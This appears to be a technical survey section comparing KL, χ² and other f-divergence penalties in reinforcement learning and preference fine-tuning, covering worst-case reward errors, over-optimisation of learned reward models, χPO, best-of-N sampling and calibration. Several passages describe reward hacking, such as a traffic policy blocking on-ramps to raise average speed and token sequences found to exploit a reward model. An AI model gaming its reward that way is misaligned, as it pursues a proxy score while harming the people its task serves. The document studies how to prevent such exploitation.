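If the penalty is convex, some error turns this inequality into an equality for each policy. Maximising J is therefore the same as maximising true reward against an adversary who chooses Δ and pays the learner H*(Δ). Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the details for KL and the other α-divergences. With averages and variances taken under π0, the prices for the two main penalties are:

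- **KL:** (1/η) log(average of e^(ηΔ))
- **χ²:** average of Δ + (η/2) × variance of Δ, unless Δ is so uneven that the best policy for it would drop an action

A penalty fully guards against a reward error if it guarantees that the true reward is still at least J. The KL penalty guarantees this for the errors Δ for which the average of e^(ηΔ) is at most 1.

### The worst case makes every action equal

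For an f-divergence, the adversary's best reduction to the reward of action a is f′(x)/η, plus a constant that is the same for every action. The constant doesn't matter, because reducing every reward by a further 0.1 also raises the adversary's penalty for changing rewards by 0.1.

This table shows the worst case for the best penalised policies in the three-action example, where π0 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and η = 2. The rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 are now the training rewards, which may be wrong.

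| Action | Training reward | KL reduction | Reward left under KL | χ² reduction | Reward left under χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.38 | 0.38 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The adversary's KL reductions add nothing to J, so J equals the 0.38 that remains after them. Its χ² reductions leave 0.25 but add 0.11 to J, so J is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36.

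The remaining rewards are equal because the optimal policy satisfies the earlier condition, f′(x) = η(r̂(a) − λ). In game terms, the learner and the adversary are in equilibrium. Brekelmans and colleagues note that the equality fails for suboptimal policies and for actions that the policy has dropped. For example, the χ² policy never takes A at η = 8, and the slope formula gives a remaining reward of 0.125 for A, compared with 0.44 for both B and C.

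The KL and χ² reductions differ only by a constant, 0.13. The reductions for any two penalties differ only by a constant if their best policies give every action nonzero probability, because the worst-case error is then always the training reward minus a constant. In the worst case, therefore, all the differences between actions in the training reward are false.

Brekelmans and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid world with a reward of 5 for reaching a pill and −1 for stepping in water. In the state next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

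### Rare and common actions

The choice of f matters for all the other errors. Suppose that η = 20 and that the reward used in training is too high by 1 for a single action and correct for the rest. This table shows the effect of that error.

| Reference probability of the overrated action | χ² | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00001 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| One in two | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

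The χ² penalty protects almost completely against an error on a very rare action, while KL loses a substantial part of the guarantee. Neither protects much when the overrated action is common. Forward KL does slightly better in that case, which agrees with Brekelmans and colleagues' plots for a two-action problem. In those plots, at η = 10, the set of free errors was wider for α = −1 than for KL, and narrower for α = 3.

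The strength of the penalty also changes which reward errors count as small. As the penalty becomes heavier, the measured size of an error approaches its average under π0, so large errors on rare actions add little to it. As the penalty becomes weaker, the measured size approaches the largest overestimate for any action that π0 can take.

### Do these errors resemble those of a reward model?

The price of an error is never less than the average error under π0, because the penalty is zero at π0. A free error therefore cannot overrate the reference policy's actions on average. In the table for the three-action example, the KL adversary can lower C by 0.62 only because it also raises A by 0.38. If C's reward is too high and the other rewards are correct, the error is never free.

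Even if a reward model's errors average to zero under π0, the average of e^(ηΔ) is above 1 unless the model is exactly right about every action that π0 can take. Any such error makes the guarantee weaker than J, by an amount that depends on the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that C's true reward is 0 instead of 1. The learner doesn't know this and trains with η = 2.

| | χ² | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
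|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised value J | 0.363 | 0.384 | 0.417 |
| Price of the error | 0.190 | 0.247 | 0.325 |
| Guaranteed true reward | 0.173 | 0.137 | 0.092 |
| Actual true reward | 0.225 | 0.189 | 0.124 |

Unpenalised training would produce a policy that always takes C and earns nothing, whereas the untrained reference earns 0.15. The forward KL policy is therefore worse than no training, and only χ² guarantees an improvement.

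The order is the same when η is tuned so that each policy has an expected training reward of 0.53. The actual rewards are then about 0.24 for χ², 0.19 for KL and 0.14 for forward KL. The order reverses if B is the worthless action instead of C, because the χ² policy gives B more probability than the other two policies do.

For χ², the guarantee can be written as a comparison with the reference. If every action keeps some probability, the definitions above give

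gain in true reward over π0 ≥ (η/2) × (variance of r̂ − variance of Δ)

Training is therefore certain to help if the errors have lower variance under π0 than the training rewards. In the example, the variance is 0.09 for the errors and 0.1125 for the rewards. Data from the reference policy can help estimate both variances. KL has no such simple test, because its guarantee depends on the average of e^(ηΔ), which a few large errors on rare responses can dominate.

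Neither penalty helps much against a broad, systematic error. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers share a feature, such as being long, and the reward model overrates them all by 1. The "one in two" row above gives the resulting losses. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this error removes nearly the whole guarantee at η = 20.

### Sequential problems and entropy bonuses

Husain and colleagues proved the duality for any concave objective defined on how often a policy visits each situation and action. This covers penalised reward, imitation learning, and exploration without a reward. They also showed that the trained policy is optimal for the worst-case reward when no penalty is applied.

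That second result is weaker than it sounds. For penalties that meet a technical condition, Husain and colleagues show that the worst-case reward for an action is V(s) − γ × (average of V over the next situations), where V(s) is the value of situation s and γ is the discount factor. This reward makes every action in a situation equally good, so every policy is optimal.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, tested whether entropy bonuses make policies robust to reward errors. They scored each policy on its worst-case reward in four simulated control tasks, and only maximum-entropy training did well. But this worst-case reward is r − log π(a), whose average is the entropy-regularised objective, so the test mainly shows that maximum-entropy training maximises its own objective better than the alternatives do.

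An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform reference produce the same policy, but they can suggest opposite conclusions about robustness. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the worst-case reduction under an entropy bonus is (1/η) log π(a), which is never positive, so the adversary only raises rewards. Even leaving the rewards unchanged incurs a penalty for the adversary. They also note that an appendix by Eysenbach and Levine suggests that a stronger bonus can make a policy less robust. Using the KL penalty for the analysis removes both problems. The two objectives differ by a constant, (log K)/η for K actions, which shifts J and the adversary's penalty on reward changes equally and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

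### When the environment changes

A robot may also face a heavier object or a new obstacle, which changes the transitions between situations and not the reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on performance under changed transitions, but it requires training on a different reward. For T steps and a positive reward r, the training reward is

(1/T) log r + (entropy of the next situation)

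The second term requires knowledge of the environment unless the randomness is the same everywhere. They state that maximum-entropy training is not robust in this sense for the reward it trains on.

The set of environments that their bound covers is also hard to interpret. Their measure of change sums the ratio (old probability)/(new probability) over all pairs of action and next situation, then takes the logarithm. They show that the adversary's budget per step is the entropy of the policy plus that of the next situation, so more random policies get a larger budget. If nothing changes, every ratio is 1 and the measure is the logarithm of the number of possible pairs. The budget cannot exceed that logarithm, and equals it only if all the pairs are equally likely. In problems with finitely many actions and situations, the original environment therefore usually falls outside the set, just as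 the original reward did.

The experiments are better evidence. In one task, a simulated robot pushes a puck to a goal, and Eysenbach and Levine added an obstacle after training. The policy from standard training had learned a single route, which the obstacle blocked, while the maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got past. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst shift in the position of the hole. Both policies coped with small shifts, but only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger shifts. When they moved the puck during an episode, only the policy with the largest entropy bonus withstood large disturbances. These results show that varied behaviour can help, but the tests cover only a few kinds of change, all in simulation.

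*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* explains that a penalty on the policy alone cannot cover transition errors in general, because the harm from arriving in the wrong situation depends on the values of the situations. Suppose an action should lead to a situation worth 10, but 10% of the time it leads to another. Ignoring discounting, the error leaves the expected value unchanged if the other situation is also worth 10, and lowers it by 1 if that situation is worth 0. A KL penalty is the same in both cases because it compares only action probabilities.

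The paper therefore starts from the errors and derives the penalty. If the reward errors in a situation have a Euclidean length of at most ρ, and the transition errors a length of at most κ, the penalty is

(length of π) × (ρ + κγ × length of V)

where V lists the values of all situations. Each length is the square root of the sum of squares. This formula is cautious, because it allows "transitions" that are not valid probabilities. It charges for transition errors even if every situation is worth 10. Later work restricted the errors to valid probabilities, which makes the policy less conservative but takes more computation.

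The method also needs κ to be small. With 100 situations and γ = 0.99, the Bellman updates are guaranteed to converge only if κ is below about 0.001. The method's main advantage is speed. On a 5 × 5 grid, planning took 0.03 seconds, compared with 118.6 seconds for a standard robust method that solves an optimisation problem at every update. In three simulated physics tasks, its policies were about as robust to changed dynamics as those from a standard robust method. Both sets of policies were usually more robust than those from ordinary training, although changes to the pole's mass in CartPole made no difference.

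### Objectives that name the errors first

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) apply the same approach to language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They choose a set of plausible rewards and optimise against the worst of them, with no KL penalty in the objective. The Wasserstein distance here compares distributions of rewards, not policies. They show that, for each prompt, the set reduces to the rewards whose absolute errors, summed over all responses, are at most δ.

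The usual robust objective maximises the worst-case reward. With this set, the adversary spends the whole budget on lowering the policy's most likely response, so the objective is expected training reward minus δ times the largest probability. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, which is the shortfall against the policy that would have been best for the same true reward. The worst-case regret of a policy is

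δ + max over a of (r̂(a) − δπ(a)) − Σ π(a) r̂(a)

Here the adversary uses its whole budget to raise the reward of one response that has a high training reward but too little probability. In the three-action example, the two objectives give these probabilities for A, B and C.

| Budget δ | Smallest worst-case regret | Highest worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.08, 0.33, 0.58 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

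At δ = 1, the worst-case reward objective does not distinguish between B and C, although C's training reward is twice as high, and at δ = 2 it does not depend on the training reward. The regret objective keeps the ranking, which is why Wang and colleagues consider it less pessimistic.

The regret policy at δ = 1 is the same as the policy that the sparse Tsallis bonus produced at η = 1 in an earlier section. The two formulas agree, with η = 1/δ, as long as the gaps between the best response and the other responses with nonzero probability add up to no more than δ. So an objective defined by the reward errors it guards against can produce the same policy as a familiar regulariser.

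Neither objective uses the reference policy. The rule allows an error of the same size on a common response as on one that the reward model has never seen. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues increase the budget for a prompt as the policy moves away from the reference. They justify this with a bound on the average size of the error under the current policy:

average error ≤ (1/λ) × [KL(π‖π0) + log(average of e^(λ × error) under π0)]

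for any positive λ. This is the KL price inequality from the start of this section, with λ in place of η. They treat the last term as a constant because it doesn't depend on the current policy. It is unknown, though, and it can be large if the reward model is badly wrong about a few rare responses.

The training method adds a bonus to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group. The bonus favours sampled answers that the adversary would be likely to raise. A separate "gold" reward, which training did not use, measured quality. The method's highest score was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for plain GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for the worst-case reward objective.

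These are peak scores, so reaching them in practice would require knowing when to stop. The algorithm also estimates the adversary's choice from a small group of answers and rescales their probabilities within the group. The exact guarantee applies to a policy that can set the probability of every response to each prompt separately. A language model with shared parameters can only approximate such a policy.

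## Do penalties other than KL prevent over-optimisation of a learned reward?

A reward model trained on human ratings is least reliable on responses that rarely appear in its data, and maximising its score can push a policy towards those responses. Over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. The usual defence is a KL penalty. A χ² penalty has better guarantees against this failure and has beaten KL in several small experiments, but it also restricts real improvements.

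### A large gain at almost no KL

Suppose that a response has the same true reward as every other response, but the reward model overrates it by 1,000. Its reference probability is one in a million. A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand gains about 1 in average learned reward and nothing in true reward. The KL divergence from the reference is only 0.006, while the χ² divergence is about 1.

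*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any level of learned reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds that reward while staying below that limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL can hardly raise it, so nearly all the gain in learned reward comes from errors in the learned reward.

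The proof takes all responses whose error exceeds a high threshold t and raises their total probability to about 1/t, which adds at least about 1 to the average learned reward. This table shows the resulting divergences for three kinds of tail.

| Chance of an error above t | KL, t = 1,000 | KL, t = 1,000,000 | χ², t = 1,000 | χ², t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 0.99 | 1.0 | Over 10^400 | Over 10^400 |
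| 1/t³ | 0.013 | 0.00003 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/t^1.5 | 0.002 | 0.000006 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

In the second row, KL nearly vanishes while χ² grows. In the third row the errors have infinite variance, and χ² fails too.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

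To see which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is some evidence that KL's worst failure was not a problem for that model, although light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. They add that training may never find the harmful low-KL policies, and that a bounded reward rules them out.

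Exploiting a reward model can itself create heavy tails, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). In its experiment, an attack searched for token sequences that exploit the reward model. A separate "gold" reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and then levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²), so the result also gives indirect support to χ² penalties.

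### The variance bound

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality explains why χ² registers changes that KL misses. Let Δ(a) be the learned reward minus the true reward, and x the probability ratio π(a)/π0(a). Moving from π0 to π changes the average error by

Σ (π(a) − π0(a)) Δ(a) = average under π0 of (x − 1)(Δ − average Δ)

The average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

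error gained ≤ √(variance of Δ under π0 × χ²)

In the one-in-a-million example, the variance and the χ² divergence are both about 1, so the bound is about 1, which is also the actual gain. No such bound exists for KL, because a policy can gain 1 from errors with a variance of 1 at an arbitrarily small KL if the errors are large and rare enough.

The bound is useful only if you know the variance, and ordinary checks can badly underestimate it. In the example, a single response accounts for nearly all of the variance. A developer who compared the learned and true rewards on 10,000 responses from the reference policy would have a 99% chance of missing that response.

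### χ² preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* introduced a training method based on this bound, χ² preference optimisation (χPO). χPO slightly modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model.

DPO relies on the formula for the optimal policy under KL. Rearranged, it gives the reward as (1/η) log x plus a constant, so any policy implies a reward for every response. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards fit people's choices. If the preferred response has ratio x₊ and the rejected one x₋, the loss is

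−log σ((1/η) × [φ(x₊) − φ(x₋)]), with φ(x) = log x

where σ is the logistic function. χPO uses φ(x) = x + log x instead, which is the slope of the mixed χ² penalty. It also clips the difference in implied reward to at most twice the largest possible reward in either direction.

Suppose η = 10, the implied rewards of the two responses should differ by 1, and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. DPO then has to make the preferred response about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, whereas χPO has to make it only 8.8 times as likely.

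The penalty includes a KL term because a pure χ² penalty can make some of the policy's probabilities exactly zero. Many different low rewards would produce the same zero, so the reward could not be recovered from the policy. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows that the guarantee is the same if the KL term has any smaller positive weight.

### The guarantee on true reward

The guarantee for χPO concerns true reward with no penalty counted, unlike the coverage results for penalised objectives in an earlier section. Let C be the average ratio x over the responses of the policy the learner is compared with, which equals 1 + χ² for that policy. With n comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and a suitable η, the shortfall is at most of order

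V e^(2R) √(C log N/n)

where R is the largest reward, V limits the differences in implied reward, and N is the number of candidate policies. This is a single-policy guarantee, because C depends only on the comparison policy.

A simplified version of the proof uses a pure χ² penalty. Let s be the standard deviation of the reward error under π0, and let D be the χ² divergence of the comparison policy. The shortfall is then at most

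s√D + D/(2η) + ηs²/2

The first term covers the possibility that the learned reward underrates the comparison policy, and the second is that policy's penalty. The third limits how far the learner can overrate the policy it chooses. It is the loss that an error causes under the χ² penalty, as given in the previous section, but without the average error, which cancels. Under KL, this loss can be far larger for the same s.

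At the best η, the three terms add up to 2s√D. For example, if s = 0.1 and the comparison policy makes each of its responses five times as likely as under π0, then D = 4 and the shortfall is at most 0.4.

The guarantee weakens quickly as R grows, because the bound includes a factor of e^(2R), which comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preferences and is 7.4 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5. The best η depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and if η is not set using C, the bound grows like C instead of √C. The guarantee also assumes that preferences come from a reward. If preferences can be cyclic, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that single-policy coverage is not enough for any algorithm.

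### A case where DPO fails

The same paper gives an example with four responses. A safe response has a reference probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner isn't told which is which. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0.

The data has a fair chance of containing neither rare response, so the learner may guess wrong. If it does, with n = 1,000 and η = 14, the KL policy gives the bad response 52% of the probability and earns 0.26 less reward than the safe response. The mixed χ² policy gives the bad response 0.4% and earns only 0.005 less than the safe response.

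Strengthening the KL penalty by lowering η to 7 reduces the KL policy's loss here to about 0.03. The paper therefore uses a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every η.

The example also reproduces a known oddity of DPO, which sometimes lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. At η = 14, the probability of the safe response falls from 50% to 48% and that of the fourth response falls to almost zero, so every response in the data becomes less likely.

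### How χPO performed

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* compares χPO with DPO at summarising online posts, using Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged each model's summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| η | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
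| 200 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO, the difference is not significant. χPO degrades much less than DPO with long training and weak penalties. But it did not eliminate over-optimisation, since it lost about eight points between the second and fourth passes at η = 20.

Part of χPO's advantage over DPO probably comes from its mixed penalty being heavier than KL at the same η. The χPO models also had a much lower KL divergence from the reference than the DPO models. The experiment tried only two values of η, and DPO did better at the smaller one, so an even smaller η might have closed more of the gap.

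*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tests χPO independently on larger models. The paper's own method, PEPO, splits the data, trains a separate model on each part, and favours responses to which all the models assign high probability. The table shows win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, with each method at its best epoch.

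| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO clearly improved on both initial models, but it came second to PEPO, and on Llama its lead over the last method was within the margin of error. Barla and colleagues attribute the gap to the data. Their preference pairs came from a pool of other language models, including GPT-4, while χPO's guarantee assumes that the responses came from the reference policy. Many developers train on such borrowed data, so this is an important limitation. The gap narrowed in a simulated bandit when the reference policy generated the data.

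### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Hand-written reward functions can fail in the same way. In a traffic simulation, a policy that maximises average speed, a seemingly reasonable substitute for short commutes, learns to block motorway on-ramps with self-driving cars. This keeps motorway traffic moving fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy but earning less true reward than the base policy.

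The variance bound shows when a gain in the proxy is real. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an unrelated error with a variance of 1. A policy can gain at most √χ² from that error, so

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

For example, suppose χ² = 1 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the most this χ² allows. The true reward is then guaranteed to rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.8, but by only 0.15 if it is 0.3.

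The theorem does not guarantee that any policy makes the right-hand side positive. A designer also cannot measure ρ without access to the true reward, so a penalty strength based on the theorem is partly a guess.

### Why visits matter as well as actions

Like the penalty in PRO-RL, the χ² divergence in this bound compares how often two policies visit each combination of situation and action. Most training methods instead compare the action probabilities in each situation, and small differences in those probabilities can add up.

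Suppose a base policy moves left or right with equal probability, while a new policy moves right 60% of the time. The KL divergence at each step is only 0.02. But after 400 steps the new policy is 80 places to the right on average, and the base policy gets that far only a few times in 100,000 runs. The average per-step penalty is therefore small even if the proxy reward is wrong in the states the new policy reaches.

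Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy let patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost none of the possible penalties on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one response to one prompt, but they differ once the model holds long conversations or uses tools.

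Penalising visits is harder because no formula gives their frequencies. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second neural network to distinguish the base policy's visits from the new policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio between the two policies' visit frequencies.

The experiments covered four simulated control problems and one language-model task, in which a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. "Visits" refers to combinations of situation and action. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

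| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | Same as actions | 6.86 |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | Same as actions | 9.17 |
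| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not run | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose problem, penalising visits instead of actions helped most, and replacing KL with χ² then added little. χ² was much better than KL only in the grid world. For the language model, χ² beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). In the pandemic problem, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24.

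These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. A designer with only the proxy could not do that. χ² and visit penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, which may be their more useful advantage in practice.

### Choosing among sampled responses

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. No response becomes more than N times as likely as under the reference policy, so this limit acts as a weak penalty. A larger N raises the chance of finding a good response, but also of finding one that the reward model badly overrates.

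Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a χ² alternative that separates the amount of computation from the strength of the penalty. It has three steps:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, η × (score − λ)) is 1.
3. Draw fresh responses and accept each one with a probability proportional to max(0, η × (score − λ)). Return the first that passes.

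Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and η = 5. The threshold is 0.4, so the method rejects the first two and is three times as likely to accept the fourth as the third. Best-of-4 would always choose the fourth.

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues prove that, in some problems, every method loses at least ε√C/4 in true reward. Their method's loss is within a constant factor of this bound if η is set correctly. In the worst case, best-of-N loses at least on the order of ε^(2/3), even with the best N. For ε = 0.001, ignoring other factors, best-of-N would lose 0.01 and their method 0.001.

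The χ² method also needs fewer samples than the corresponding KL method. With scores between 0 and 1, the number needed is roughly proportional to η for χ² but can grow like e^η for KL. At η = 20, KL can need hundreds of millions of samples where χ² needs some tens.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of the χ² method stayed almost level after its initial rise. Huang and colleagues note that a well-chosen N may be enough when the reference policy covers good responses evenly. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the choice between the two methods depends on the tail of the reward distribution. Best-of-N does well if extreme scores are usually genuine, but the more cautious χ² method is safer if they are usually errors.

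### Noisy and private labels

The labels themselves can be wrong, because raters make mistakes or attackers tamper with them. Developers may also flip some labels at random to protect the raters' privacy. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts χPO to these cases by replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared one. Leaving aside adjustments for privacy, its loss for each pair is

[2σ(difference in implied reward) − 1 − label]²

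where the label is 1 or −1. If the policy implies a reward difference of 10 in favour of one response and the label favours the other, the logarithmic loss is about 10, while the squared loss can never exceed 4. A few wrong labels therefore have less influence on training.

Earlier guarantees for a robust form of DPO assumed that each label flips with a known probability, whereas SquareχPO also allows a fraction of the labels to be wrong in any pattern. The χ² penalty has the same purpose as before, and it cannot correct a bias that most raters share.

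### What a stronger penalty can block

As earlier examples showed, a χ² penalty also keeps down the probability of rare responses that deserve their high scores. The variance bound applies to real gains as well as to errors, so the true reward can rise by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under π0.

Suppose a prompt has one correct answer, and training should raise its probability to 50%. If the reference policy gives it 10%, this requires a χ² divergence of 1.8 and a KL divergence of 0.5. If the reference policy gives it 0.01%, the χ² divergence is about 2,500 and the KL divergence is only 3.9. A χ² penalty is therefore a poor choice if a reliable checker verifies the answers and the aim is to find rare solutions to hard problems. The penalty makes more sense if the score comes from a reward model that has seen few of these rare responses.

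A penalty can leave much of the possible improvement unrealised. In the traffic and glucose problems studied by Laidlaw and colleagues, training with the χ² penalty on visits achieved about 85% of the gain over the base policy that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic problem, it achieved only 11%.

Over-optimisation can also occur when training on answers that a program can check. *ARMOR* (2026) describes training reward continuing to rise late in such training while accuracy on validation problems collapses. According to its review of related work, researchers in this area have used divergences other than KL mainly to keep answers diverse. The paper's remedy is to add samples from outside the current policy rather than change the divergence, so it does not test χ² in this setting.

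The earlier result that the choice of divergence matters little close to the reference also seems to hold for language models. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, and penalties based on forward and reverse KL gave similar rewards at the same distance from the reference. The paper also shows that one incorrect way of coding the KL penalty does not enforce it at all. An experiment with that error in its KL baseline would in effect compare a new penalty with no penalty, which would make the new one look better than it is.

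Some researchers try to avoid the drawbacks of a penalty by applying it only where the learned reward is wrong. *GARDO* (2025), a method for image generators, is based on the observation that a learned reward does no harm when it ranks two images in the same order as the true reward. It therefore varies the penalty across samples.

Another approach is to make the reward model score unfamiliar responses conservatively. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained on an ordinary reward model, but the policy trained on the conservative one did better without the penalty.

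## What changes when KL is replaced in preference fine-tuning?

Over-optimisation is one reason to look for an alternative to KL. Another is that models fine-tuned with a KL penalty tend to give less varied answers, and their probabilities can become a worse guide to how often they are right. Researchers have tested other penalties on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Some keep answers more varied and a few have beaten KL on quality, but most of the comparisons don't separate the effect of the choice of penalty from the effect of its strength.

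### Direct preference optimisation with other divergences

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended direct preference optimisation (DPO) to other f-divergences. They rearranged the condition for the best penalised policy into

r = (1/η) f′(x) + λ

The normalising constant λ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two responses. The loss is therefore the DPO loss from the previous section, with f′(x) in place of log x.

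As with χ² preference optimisation (χPO), this works only if the best policy gives every response some probability. Wang and colleagues therefore require f′ to be invertible and to have no finite value at x = 0. Forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences with α between 0 and 1 meet these requirements, but total variation and pure χ² do not. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, found that for any smooth f, convex or not, whose slope has a limit at zero, the exact condition is that this limit is minus infinity.

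The choice of f changes how a model can fit a preference. Suppose again that η = 10 and the two rewards should differ by 1, so the slopes must differ by 10. Under KL, the model can raise the probability of the preferred response, lower that of the rejected one, or do both. Under forward KL, the slope −1/x is always negative, so raising the probability of the preferred response is not enough. The probability of the rejected response must also fall below a tenth of its reference value.

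### Accuracy against diversity

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data. To measure diversity, they generated 25 responses to each test prompt. In this table, accuracy is how often the trained model ranks the human-preferred response above the other one. The α values follow the earlier convention, in which α = 1 is reverse KL.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Similarity between responses (self-BLEU) | Distinct word pairs |
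|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.7 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.3 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Diversity rises as accuracy falls, and forward KL is only slightly more accurate than chance. Every accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, so the test probably used 256 pairs, which gives a standard error of about three points. If so, Jensen–Shannon classified only one fewer pair correctly than KL, but the gap between KL and forward KL is too large to be noise.

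This is an early result on a small model. It doesn't show that changing the divergence works better than changing η, since a heavier KL penalty would also keep responses more varied at some cost in accuracy. In a separate test on film reviews, Wang and colleagues ran every version of DPO at η = 10, and for the dialogue test they copied the training settings of the original DPO work. Later researchers have nevertheless treated the ranking as settled. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) left other divergences out of its experiments on the grounds that Wang and colleagues had already shown reverse KL to work best.

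### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model gives its answers and how often they are right. Wang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning with an f-divergence penalty, for any strictly convex f, raises this error by no more than a bound that shrinks to zero as the divergence from the starting model does. For KL, the bound is 2√(2 × KL), averaged over prompts.

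Since calibration error can't exceed 1, the limit is uninformative once KL reaches 0.125. In an earlier example, raising the probability of a correct answer from 10% to 50% took a KL of 0.5, so the theorem is informative only for very light fine-tuning.

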